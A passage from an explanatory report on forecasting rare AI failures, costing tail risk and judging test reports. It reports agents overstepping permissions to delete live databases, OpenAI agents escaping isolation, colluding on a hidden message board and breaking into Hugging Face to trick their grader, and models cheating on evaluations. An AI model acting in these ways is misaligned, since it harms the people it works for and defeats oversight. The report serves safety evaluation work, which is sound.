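1. Draw m test queries from the distribution expected in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each one.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S = a × score + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher. For the i-th highest score, S is about i/(m + 1).
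5. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The conversion in step 3 is useful because a line can go above 1, but a probability cannot. The score can take any value, and every value converts back to a valid probability.

Suppose a test of 999 queries gives a score of −2 at the top 1% and −1.5 at the top 0.1%. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. The line through these two points has a = −4.6 and b = −13.8, so the score rises by 0.5 each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

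| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 0 | 37% | Forecast |

(The formula printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed. With that sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.6%.)

Even if the line is exactly right, the worst query in a particular deployment depends on chance. In this example, the worst of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability between 12% and 42% in nine out of ten deployments.

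Real scores may not follow a straight line. Jones and colleagues compare the method to training language models, where the logarithm of the model's error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing effort rises. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but experiments have to show whether it works.

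### Three forecasts from the same line

The line gives forecasts of all three of the risk measures that Jones and colleagues use.

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Converting Q(n) back to a probability gives its forecast, which is 19% for 100,000 queries in the example.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the tester finds the number of queries, n, at which the line reaches that threshold. In the example, the line reaches 50% at about 5.4 million queries, so about one query in 5.4 million would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

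Jones and colleagues use simulation to estimate aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. They draw a failure probability for each query, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for rarer ones, and combine these probabilities. In the example, the top 1% of queries would produce between five and six bad replies in a deployment of 100,000 queries, so the aggregate risk is above 99%, even though the worst query probably has less than a 50% chance of producing one. A test that ran each of 1,000 queries once would have about a 94% chance of showing no failures.

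### What the method needs from a test

The method needs elicitation probabilities that vary from query to query. If a brittle agent has one bad case in 10,000, nearly every test of 1,000 requests would produce only probabilities of zero, which have no finite score, so the tester could not fit a line. For an erratic agent, the scores are all equal, so the worst-query risk stays the same as the number of queries increases, though the aggregate risk grows.

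The tester can replace the elicitation probability with another measure of how close an episode came to failure. For a robot, this could be the smallest distance to a person during the episode, with the sign reversed so that a higher score means more danger. The tester then gets information from every episode, including those where nothing went wrong.

Running every case many times to measure elicitation probabilities is expensive when testing an agent, since 1,000 cases with 100 runs each require 100,000 episodes. But the line is fitted to only the ten highest scores, so the tester can stop running a case once its score is clearly not among them. Importance sampling can also reduce the number of runs.

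### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers divided these into simulated tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the worst query in the deployment. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

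For comparison, they used the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in each test and predicts the highest score from it. This method relies on typical queries to predict extreme ones. The table shows how far the forecasts typically were from the true values.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Wrong by a factor of 47 | Wrong by a factor of 235 |
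| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 19 | 330 |

The line's forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The typical error was a factor of 47, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by far more than that. Larger tests reduced the typical error, from a factor of about 105 with 100 queries to 22 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

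The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate can hide a real danger. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time. The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%.

These large factors look worse than they are, because many of the probabilities were extremely small. A forecast of one in a trillion is harmless even if the true probability is one in a billion. The probabilities were so small because the researchers usually measured the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, word for word, to save computing time. This shortcut also makes the experiment less realistic, since a model can give away the same information in many other words.

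A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query and checked whether each reply contained a key term from the dangerous instructions. Forecasts of worst-query risk for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but at least one deployment query did, the forecast was also above 50% three times out of four, so the developer would have had no warning in a quarter of these cases.

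### Forecasting power-seeking choices

The second set of experiments had no attackers. Companies that build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "you assist with international business law". Some system prompts might accidentally make harmful choices more likely. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields of work and 15 tones, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each.

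There were 41 questions about the model seeking power, 33 about it avoiding shutdown and 33 about it copying itself or important information elsewhere. In one of the power-seeking questions, a government agency wants help, and the model can either analyse the agency's existing policies or create new ones from scratch. Creating new policies counted as power-seeking. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model would choose the harmful answer under a given system prompt.

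Forecasts of the worst system prompt were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the test made the harmful answer the more likely one, and in those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions into one measure, neither method was clearly better.

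Taking power in a real task also requires more than choosing option A in a quiz, because an agent would have to make a series of choices and its tools would have to work. These results are therefore weak evidence about how often agents would seek power, though they are good evidence that the tail of a model's scores can be regular without an attacker.

A forecast can also help a tester plan a search for failures. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model and spending it on fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

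### Forecasts over unseen queries without a line

Angell and colleagues used their importance sampling estimates to forecast the risk of new queries from the actual chance of a harmful reply, instead of the chance of one fixed sentence. If F is the share of test queries whose risk is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − F^n.

For example, if one test query in 1,000 has more than a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance that 500 new queries include at least one such query is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

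They tested this on their 7,725 reworded requests by estimating F from a random 30% and predicting the worst of the other 70%. The predictions were close to the truth at a range of thresholds.

This was an easy test because the "deployment" was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and the random split put different wordings of the same request on both sides, so the new queries were similar to the test queries. Also, if no test query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the formula's forecast is zero for any number of new queries. A tester forecasting a much larger deployment still has to extend a line beyond the test data, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates for that.

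A forecast also needs test queries in many wordings. In a sample of 100 requests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave at least one harmful reply in 100 attempts to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings.

### Why the forecast is usually too high

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trace part of the forecast errors to noise that affects every model, even one whose scores follow a perfect line.

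The method treats the worst of 999 test queries as a one-in-1,000 query, but by chance its true rarity could be one in 300 or one in 5,000. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the worst query's rarity is about one in 1,800, while the tenth worst's is about one in 105, close to the assumed one in 100. The method therefore treats a 17-fold difference in rarity between the two as tenfold. This makes the line too steep on average, so forecasts tend to be too high.

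The error grows with the length of the forecast. If the scores in the earlier example do follow the line, the worst of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of about 23% on average, while forecasts from tests of about 1,000 queries would average about 35% (taking both averages on the score scale). This modest error fits Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were too high more often than too low. Assigning slightly different rarities to the top ten queries can remove the average error, but not the noise.

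The shape of the tail can also make the forecast too high or too low. If scores rise more and more slowly as queries become rarer, the true curve bends below the line and the forecast is too high. This happens when scores follow a bell curve or have a maximum. For example, if a filter caps every query's elicitation probability at 5%, the line will still rise past that limit. If scores rise faster and faster, as they do when they follow a log-normal or Pareto distribution, the forecast is too low.

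A larger test reduces this problem for bell curves and log-normal distributions, because their tails look straighter the further out the tester measures. For Pareto distributions and scores with a maximum, though, the error remains comparable to the noise at any test size. The tester can plot the highest scores to look for a bend, but ten points may not be enough to show one.

### When the test misses a rare kind of failure

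The most dangerous errors arise when a rare kind of query is much more likely to cause a failure than any other. Suppose one query in 20,000 contains a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 5% chance of including one, so the line will probably be fitted only to ordinary queries and might forecast an elicitation probability of 19% for the worst of 100,000. But a deployment of that size has a 99% chance of including the trick, and its worst query will then have an elicitation probability of at least 90%.

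Fitting the scores differently would not fix this. If a model's behaviour on common queries is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, a test that contains only common queries can't predict how the model will behave on rare ones. Importance sampling has the same weakness when the tester's proposal distribution leaves out a kind of failure.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real data, using prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. They based the score on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

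This seems to conflict with the earlier results, where most forecasts were too high. A likely reason is that Jones and colleagues drew all the queries for each substance from one model following one set of instructions. Real users write about many subjects in many styles, so their prompts probably include more kinds that are rare. A developer should be cautious about using the method on real traffic, even if it has worked well on generated queries.

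### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. At each training step, they randomly split a set of tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment". They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model could make its forecasts accurate by becoming more dangerous. In a trial without a safeguard against this, the forecast error fell, but the highest chance of failure on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore blocked the part of each adjustment that would raise the risk of failure on a task.

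In the first main experiment, a small language model with 600 million parameters had a secret password in its instructions, and users tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the typical forecast error from a factor of more than 50 to a factor of less than two, measured on passwords not used in training. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts improved the forecasts much less.

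In the second experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. Only about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. Training for predictability divided the squared forecast error by 14, while training the agent to earn more reward divided it by 15. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts based on past errors, predictability training divided the error by 52 and reward training by 26. Predictability training also reduced the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible result to less than a third of its original size.

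The password result is of limited use because both kinds of training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and at that level nobody needs an accurate forecast. A version of the method that changed the model as little as possible better shows what a developer could expect. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. An earlier attempt on these prompts had ruined the models' replies.

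Training against a measurement can also make the measurement less reliable. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, 388 of them leaked the password, and afterwards none did.

The method can't prepare a model for a kind of failure missing from the training tasks. It also requires scores for deployment-sized sets of tasks during training, so it makes most sense for a developer who will later need many forecasts from small tests.

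### Forecasting in stages

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody can check that in advance because generating that many queries would cost too much.

A developer who releases a model gradually can avoid such long forecasts. After a test of 1,000 queries, the developer forecasts the worst result among 10,000, serves that many, and fits a new line to the results before expanding further. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that a tenfold forecast overestimates by about a third as much, on average, as a 1,000-fold one. Each stage also uses real queries, so a rare kind of failure can appear while the deployment is still small. Jones and colleagues suggest using the forecasts in a similar way to monitor a model in use. Forecasting in stages works only if the developer measures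 the elicitation probabilities of the new queries and early users send the same kinds of query as later ones.

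## How to put a cost on rare failures

Testers usually calculate the expected cost of an agent's failures by multiplying its estimated failure rate by the average harm per failure.

### Rate times harm

Suppose an agent earns $2 per task, but one task in a million goes wrong and costs $5 million. The expected cost is $5 million divided by a million, or $5 per task, so the agent loses $3 per task on average.

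A test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of containing no failure, in which case it shows a gain of $2 per task. If it contains one failure, it shows a loss of about $498 per task. No test of this size can give a result near the true average. Even after a million tasks in use, there is a 37% chance that no failure has occurred and the company is $2 million ahead.

Using only the most likely failure rate can make the expected cost look far too low. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is one in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is one in 100,000. The more likely rate gives an expected cost of 50 cents per task, so the agent looks profitable. Averaging over both possibilities gives 0.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $50 = $5.45, and $5 of that comes from the less likely rate. The same applies if the tester is unsure how much harm a failure would cause.

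### When a few incidents carry most of the cost

Failures of the same kind can differ enormously in harm. A deleted database might take an hour to restore, or its loss might put a company out of business. If the costs of these failures are heavy-tailed, their average depends mostly on incidents so rare that a company may never have had one.

The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an incident costs more than x is (m/x)^α. Here m is the lowest possible cost and α, the exponent, sets how quickly large costs become rarer. With m = $1,000 and α = 1.1:

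- The mean is α × m/(α − 1), or $11,000.
- The median is 2^(1/α) × m, or about $1,880.
- The costliest 1% of incidents carry a share of 0.01^(1 − 1/α), or about 66%, of the total cost.

A company with 20 incidents on record has an 82% chance of having had none from that most expensive 1%. If it has had none, the average cost in its records will be around $3,800, about a third of the true average. Halving the error of an average usually takes four times as much data, but for these costs it takes about 2,000 times as much.

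If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The average of a growing set of incidents then never settles, because eventually a new incident is large enough to push it up again. Real losses have a maximum, so their mean is finite, but it depends on that maximum, which may not be clear from past incidents. With an exponent of 0.5 and the same minimum of $1,000, the mean is about $62,000 if losses are capped at $1 million, and about $2 million if they are capped at $1 billion.

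Few agent failures have a published price, so nobody knows which exponent fits them. The figure of 1.1 is only an illustration.

### The average over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of a chosen share of cases, such as the worst 1%. For the records agent, the worst 1% of 10,000 episodes consists of 99 changes to the wrong record at $50 each and one deletion at $50,000. The CVaR at 1% is therefore (99 × $50 + $50,000)/100, or about $550. The 99% quantile was $2, because a quantile marks where the worst cases begin and does not depend on how bad they get.

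The table compares the records agent with an agent that costs exactly $5.60 on every task and with the agent that loses $5 million once in a million tasks.

| Cases included in the average | Steady agent | Records agent | Agent with the $5 million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $5.60 | $5.60 | $5 |
| Worst 1% | $5.60 | $550 | $500 |
| Worst 0.01% | $5.60 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Worst one in a million | $5.60 | $50,000 | $5 million |

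CVaR is a better summary than the mean for a company that could not survive its worst losses. The mean works well for a very large company with many independent failures, because its total loss each year will be close to the mean. A small company should calculate CVaR for its total loss over a year, since that is what could bankrupt it. If it runs the agent with the $5 million failure on a million tasks a year, failures cost an average of $5 million a year across all years, but about $22 million a year in the worst 1% of years.

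The choice of share matters a great deal. At a share of 1% or even 0.01%, CVaR is nearly the same for the last two agents in the table, although one can lose 100 times as much as the other. CVaR is also at least as hard to estimate as the mean, because it depends entirely on the rarest cases, and it is infinite whenever the mean is.

### Knight Capital

Past incidents give some idea of how large the harm can be. They also help distinguish rare failures, which even a long test would probably miss, from failures that would have appeared if anyone had tested the right case.

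One of the best-documented rare failures predates today's agents. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, an automated trading system at the American broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. Knight lost over $460 million, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US financial regulator.

Knight's system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had failed to copy an update to one of its eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a signal that had once switched that code on. The old code no longer stopped when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades and never retested the code. As a result, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades.

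Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but nothing stopped the trading when the account exceeded the limit. The positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average. Knight could not undo the loss, which pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports.

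No one had tested for this failure. The signal activated the faulty code on the eighth server every time it arrived, so a single trial order there would have revealed the problem if someone had counted the resulting trades. The SEC says a simple double-check of the update could also have prevented the loss.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading. Anyone who took that as the worst plausible loss from a software error would have underestimated the later loss by a factor of about 60.

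### Two deleted databases

In the July 2025 Replit case that Rabanser and colleagues cite, only an instruction protected the live database. Jason Lemkin, the investor who was using the assistant, said the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The assistant told him it could not restore the lost records, but a rollback worked.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, had a similar accident in April 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a staging environment, a practice copy of the live system, when it found an access token with much wider permissions than the task needed. The agent used the token to delete the live database and its backups at the hosting company Railway.

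An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full.

Nobody has published how many similar tasks these agents complete without deleting anything, so neither case has a known failure rate. The decision to delete may well have been rare, but what the agents were able to delete did not depend on chance. Anyone could have checked it without running an agent, yet the size of the possible loss went untested.

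### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it.

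The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they reached five customer datasets, an internal database, credentials and some source code. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it found no tampering with the public models.

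No total cost is public. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for computing time worth $100 million and that OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July. That figure is a demand, and the actual damage may be much higher or lower. OpenAI also paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

This failure was not rare under the conditions of the test. OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI says that late that month one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. Its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning was not running on these evaluations, but OpenAI calculates that the system's current version would have raised an alarm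 more than a day before the break-in.

The failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure also depended on their setup, and could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI later gave them the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. A failure rate from tests of the finished product would therefore have been a very poor guide to the risk inside the laboratory.

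California sued OpenAI on 16 November (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing the number of tests, but the 80 incidents make it hard to argue that such events were unforeseeable.

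Another part of the complaint is that the public should not have to pay for protection against AI companies' experiments. If an expected cost leaves out other people's losses, an agent can look profitable even when it does more harm than good.

### Limiting the cost of each failure

A company that cannot lower an agent's failure rate can still lower the cost of each failure. If the agent that earns $2 per task could never lose more than $1 million in a single failure, its expected cost would fall from $5 to $1 per task, and an average loss of $3 would become a gain of $1. A limit also protects against failures nobody has imagined, provided it does not depend on the agent's judgement.

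Limits are especially valuable when costs are heavy-tailed. In the Pareto example with an exponent of 1.1, capping the loss at $1 million reduces the average cost per incident from $11,000 to about $6,000, even though only one incident in 2,000 would reach the cap.

Permissions determine what the agent can damage. A token that could only manage web addresses could not have deleted PocketOS's database. An instruction is much weaker protection. In *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), a user told Claude Code to modify only a test copy of a project. Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds because a link between Windows folders led it to misjudge where the copy ended.

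Spending caps work only if they stop the agent automatically, which Knight's $2 million limit did not do. They also need to cover the agent's total spending, because a cap of $1,000 per episode still allows a loss of $1 million over 1,000 episodes.

Delaying some actions can make them reversible. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its policy of keeping deleted data for 48 hours before erasing it. Leaks are harder to reverse. Although a company can replace a stolen password, it cannot take back a document that strangers have read.

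Backups need to be somewhere the agent cannot reach. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, and Cross reports that he recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach. PocketOS's agent deleted the backups along with the database. The makers of a television series may have fared worse than either, since Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes months of lost work and a show that could not air.

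A backup that sometimes fails still leaves a large expected cost. Suppose restoring the data costs $50,000 and works 95% of the time, and otherwise the company loses $5 million. The average cost per agent failure is then 0.95 × $50,000 + 0.05 × $5 million = $297,500, of which $250,000 comes from failed restores. Backups are much easier to test than agents, because a tester can delete a copy of the data and restore it as often as they like without waiting for the agent to make a rare mistake.

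Human approval can also help, but it has to come before the action. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds the PocketOS deletion took. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the average rate Knight lost money, 30 minutes would cost about $300 million. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic.

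An agent may also get around the limits placed on it. OpenAI had tested the isolation around its agents, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. For a capable agent, an estimate of the expected cost of failure should therefore account for the chance that each limit fails.

### Many copies, one failure

Companies often run many copies of the same agent, and the copies may all fail at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per day of causing a $10,000 loss. The company loses $10,000 per day on average. If the copies fail independently, it will lose more than $100,000 on only about one day in 100 million.

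If the copies always fail together, the average is still $10,000 per day, but the company loses nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and $10 million on the other. A company with $1 million in reserve could easily survive small daily losses but not a $10 million loss. Even if shared failures account for only a tenth of the average loss, the company should expect a $10 million day about once every 27 years.

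Failures that happen together can also cost more than the same failures spread over time. If 1,000 databases fail at once, a support team that can restore five a day needs 200 days to restore them all, and customers may have left by then.

Copies are likely to fail together because they run the same model and often encounter the same changes. A software update, an unusual date or a malicious web page can affect all of them within minutes. People can also spread a fault. When Knight's staff tried to stop the unwanted trades, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers as well.

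Agents that communicate can spread failures among themselves. Greenblatt describes how one agent designed a way into Hugging Face's systems and hundreds were using it within hours. In an example from OpenAI, an agent hesitated because running code there would be unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Identical copies do not always act alike, and some agents refused to take part, but this did not stop the attack.

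A company can reduce this risk by updating a few copies at a time, capping the total that all copies can spend, and pausing every copy when one does something dangerous. Gradual updates help only if the updated copies do real work before the rest are updated. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but the trading programme that needed it did not begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages revealed no problems.

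### Harm that money cannot undo

Some people think irreversible harm, such as a death or a permanent loss of control over AI, should not have a price. A price implies that a large enough profit would justify the harm, even though the people who profit are usually not the ones who suffer.

Averages are also a poor guide to losses that nobody can recover from. A company that accepts a 1% chance of ruin each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century, however high its average return. The probabilities of such losses are the hardest to estimate, so a precise expected cost can be badly wrong. Rabanser and colleagues take a similar position when they treat agents' safety scores as hard constraints.

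A company that refuses to put a price on a death must still decide how much risk of death to accept. Almost every useful activity carries some risk of death, so a rule against all such risk would forbid driving and surgery. Any other limit implies a price. If a company accepts a one in a billion chance of a death on a task that earns $2, but refuses a one in 100 million chance, it is acting as if a death costs between $200 million and $2 billion. Stating the figure lets other people challenge it and helps the company decide how much to spend on prevention. The price can also include the value of whatever the harm would make impossible later.

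The two sides disagree about whether a larger benefit should justify a larger risk. With a price on failure, a task that earns $200 justifies 100 times as much risk as one that earns $2. With a fixed limit, such as aviation's one-in-a-billion target, the allowed risk is the same for both. Somebody still has to weigh costs and benefits to choose the limit, but a regulator can do this once for everyone. That is a good reason to prefer fixed limits for irreversible harm, because a company that sets its own price has an incentive to set it too low.

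## How to decide whether the evidence supports deployment

Whoever decides whether to deploy an agent often has only a test report to rely on. A result such as "30,000 episodes, no failures" means little unless they know what counted as a failure, where the test cases came from and how likely the grader was to notice one.

### What a test report must state

| Entry | What the reader should check |
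|---|---|
| Definition of failure | Does it cover harm done on tasks that the agent completed? |
| Input distribution | Where did the cases come from, and which real cases could never have appeared? |
| Number of independent episodes | How many different tasks were there, and how many earlier versions of the agent took the same test? |
| Grader error | What share of planted failures did the grader catch, and how often did it flag good episodes? |
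| Upper limit on the failure rate p | Did the tester adjust it for repeated tasks and missed failures? |
| Searches tried | How many attempts did each search make, what could it change, and which planted faults did it find? |
| Expected difference in use | How many times likelier could a dangerous case be in use, and why does the tester think so? |
| Cost assumed for a failure | Is it the highest plausible cost, and does it include other people's losses? |

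If an entry is missing, the reader should send the report back, because nobody can reconstruct it from the others.

Grader error is easy to underestimate because the failures a grader misses don't appear in the results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of runs but only 26.1% honestly, so they passed about 15% by cheating, for instance by finding the solution online. NIST, the US standards institute, had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The two audits covered different models, so closer auditing may explain only part of the 50-fold gap.

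NIST had people confirm each successful cheat it reported, but its software may have missed others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its cheating rates as lower bounds for the same reason.

Language models are still poor at finding a single bad action in a long record. Meta's HackBench contains 169 transcripts, which average 264 commands each and typically include only one cheat. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheating commands found with the share of flags that were correct. A grader that found 65% of cheats and was right in 65% of its flags would score about the same. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem for known cheats by building them into the tasks in a form that software can detect.

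The expected difference in use also needs evidence, and a test of one agent working alone may provide none. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% of them still cheated. No density ratio can correct a solo test for this effect, because a teammate's cheat has zero probability in a solo test.

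### A worked decision

Suppose an agent saves $20 per task and completes 30,000 independent test episodes without a failure. By the rule of three, the probability of failure per task is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Multiplying this limit by the cost of a failure gives an upper limit on the expected cost of failures per task, which can be compared with the $20 saved.

| Cost of a failure | Use matches the test | Cases up to ten times likelier in use |
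|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1 per task | $10 per task |
| $1 million | $100 per task | $1,000 per task |

If a failure costs $10,000, the test supports deployment even with the tenfold difference. If it costs $1 million, the test doesn't support deployment in either column.

The agent might still make money, since its true failure rate may be zero. Starting from a uniform prior, the expected failure rate is now about one in 30,000, so the $1 million failure has an expected cost of about $33 per task instead of $100. This is still more than $20, so the less cautious calculation leads to the same decision. If the failure cost $300,000, the two calculations would lead to different decisions ($30 per task at the limit, $10 on average), and the company would have to decide how cautious to be.

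The company could also collect more evidence, but it would need 1.5 million clean episodes to get the limit down to $20 per task with a $1 million failure and a tenfold difference in use. Restricting the agent so that no failure can cost more than $20,000 would usually be easier, and the 30,000 episodes would then be enough.

A weak entry elsewhere in the report can reverse the decision. Suppose the 30,000 episodes were really 3,000 tasks run ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task. They would then count as only about 5,500 independent episodes, and every figure in the table would be 5.5 times as high. The $10 in the top row would rise to $55, so the test would no longer support deployment. If the grader also caught only half of failures, it would rise to $110.

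This calculation should use the highest plausible cost of anything that counts as a failure. A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the combined rate of all failures but doesn't show what share of them would be serious, so the reader can't assume that most would be minor.

### The chance of succeeding every time

Many test reports describe how consistently the agent succeeds but give no upper bound on rare failures. A common measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%. Pass^k is relevant when nobody will check the results. If a person will check them and keep a good one, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The same agent has a pass@8 of 99.999999%.

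An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average but a pass^8 of 90%. It is much easier to use, because the company can find out which tasks not to give it.

Raising each task's measured success rate to the eighth power tends to overestimate pass^8. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task and a tester runs each task ten times, this method gives an average score of about 55%, instead of the correct 43%. The agent will pass some tasks ten times out of ten by luck, and after the eighth power is applied, these lucky results raise the average more than the unlucky ones lower it. The tester can avoid the bias by calculating, for each task, the share of all possible groups of eight runs that contain no failure.

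Pass^k is almost useless for detecting rare failures. An agent that fails once in a million runs has a pass^8 of 99.9992%. The tester would have to set k to about 843,000 to bring the score down to 43%.

Rabanser and colleagues propose a broader set of twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics cover | How the tester measures them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used | Repeats each task and compares the runs |
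| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests | Divides accuracy under each change by ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Three comparisons of the agent's stated confidence with its results | Asks the agent how confident it is after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Has a language model read the runs |

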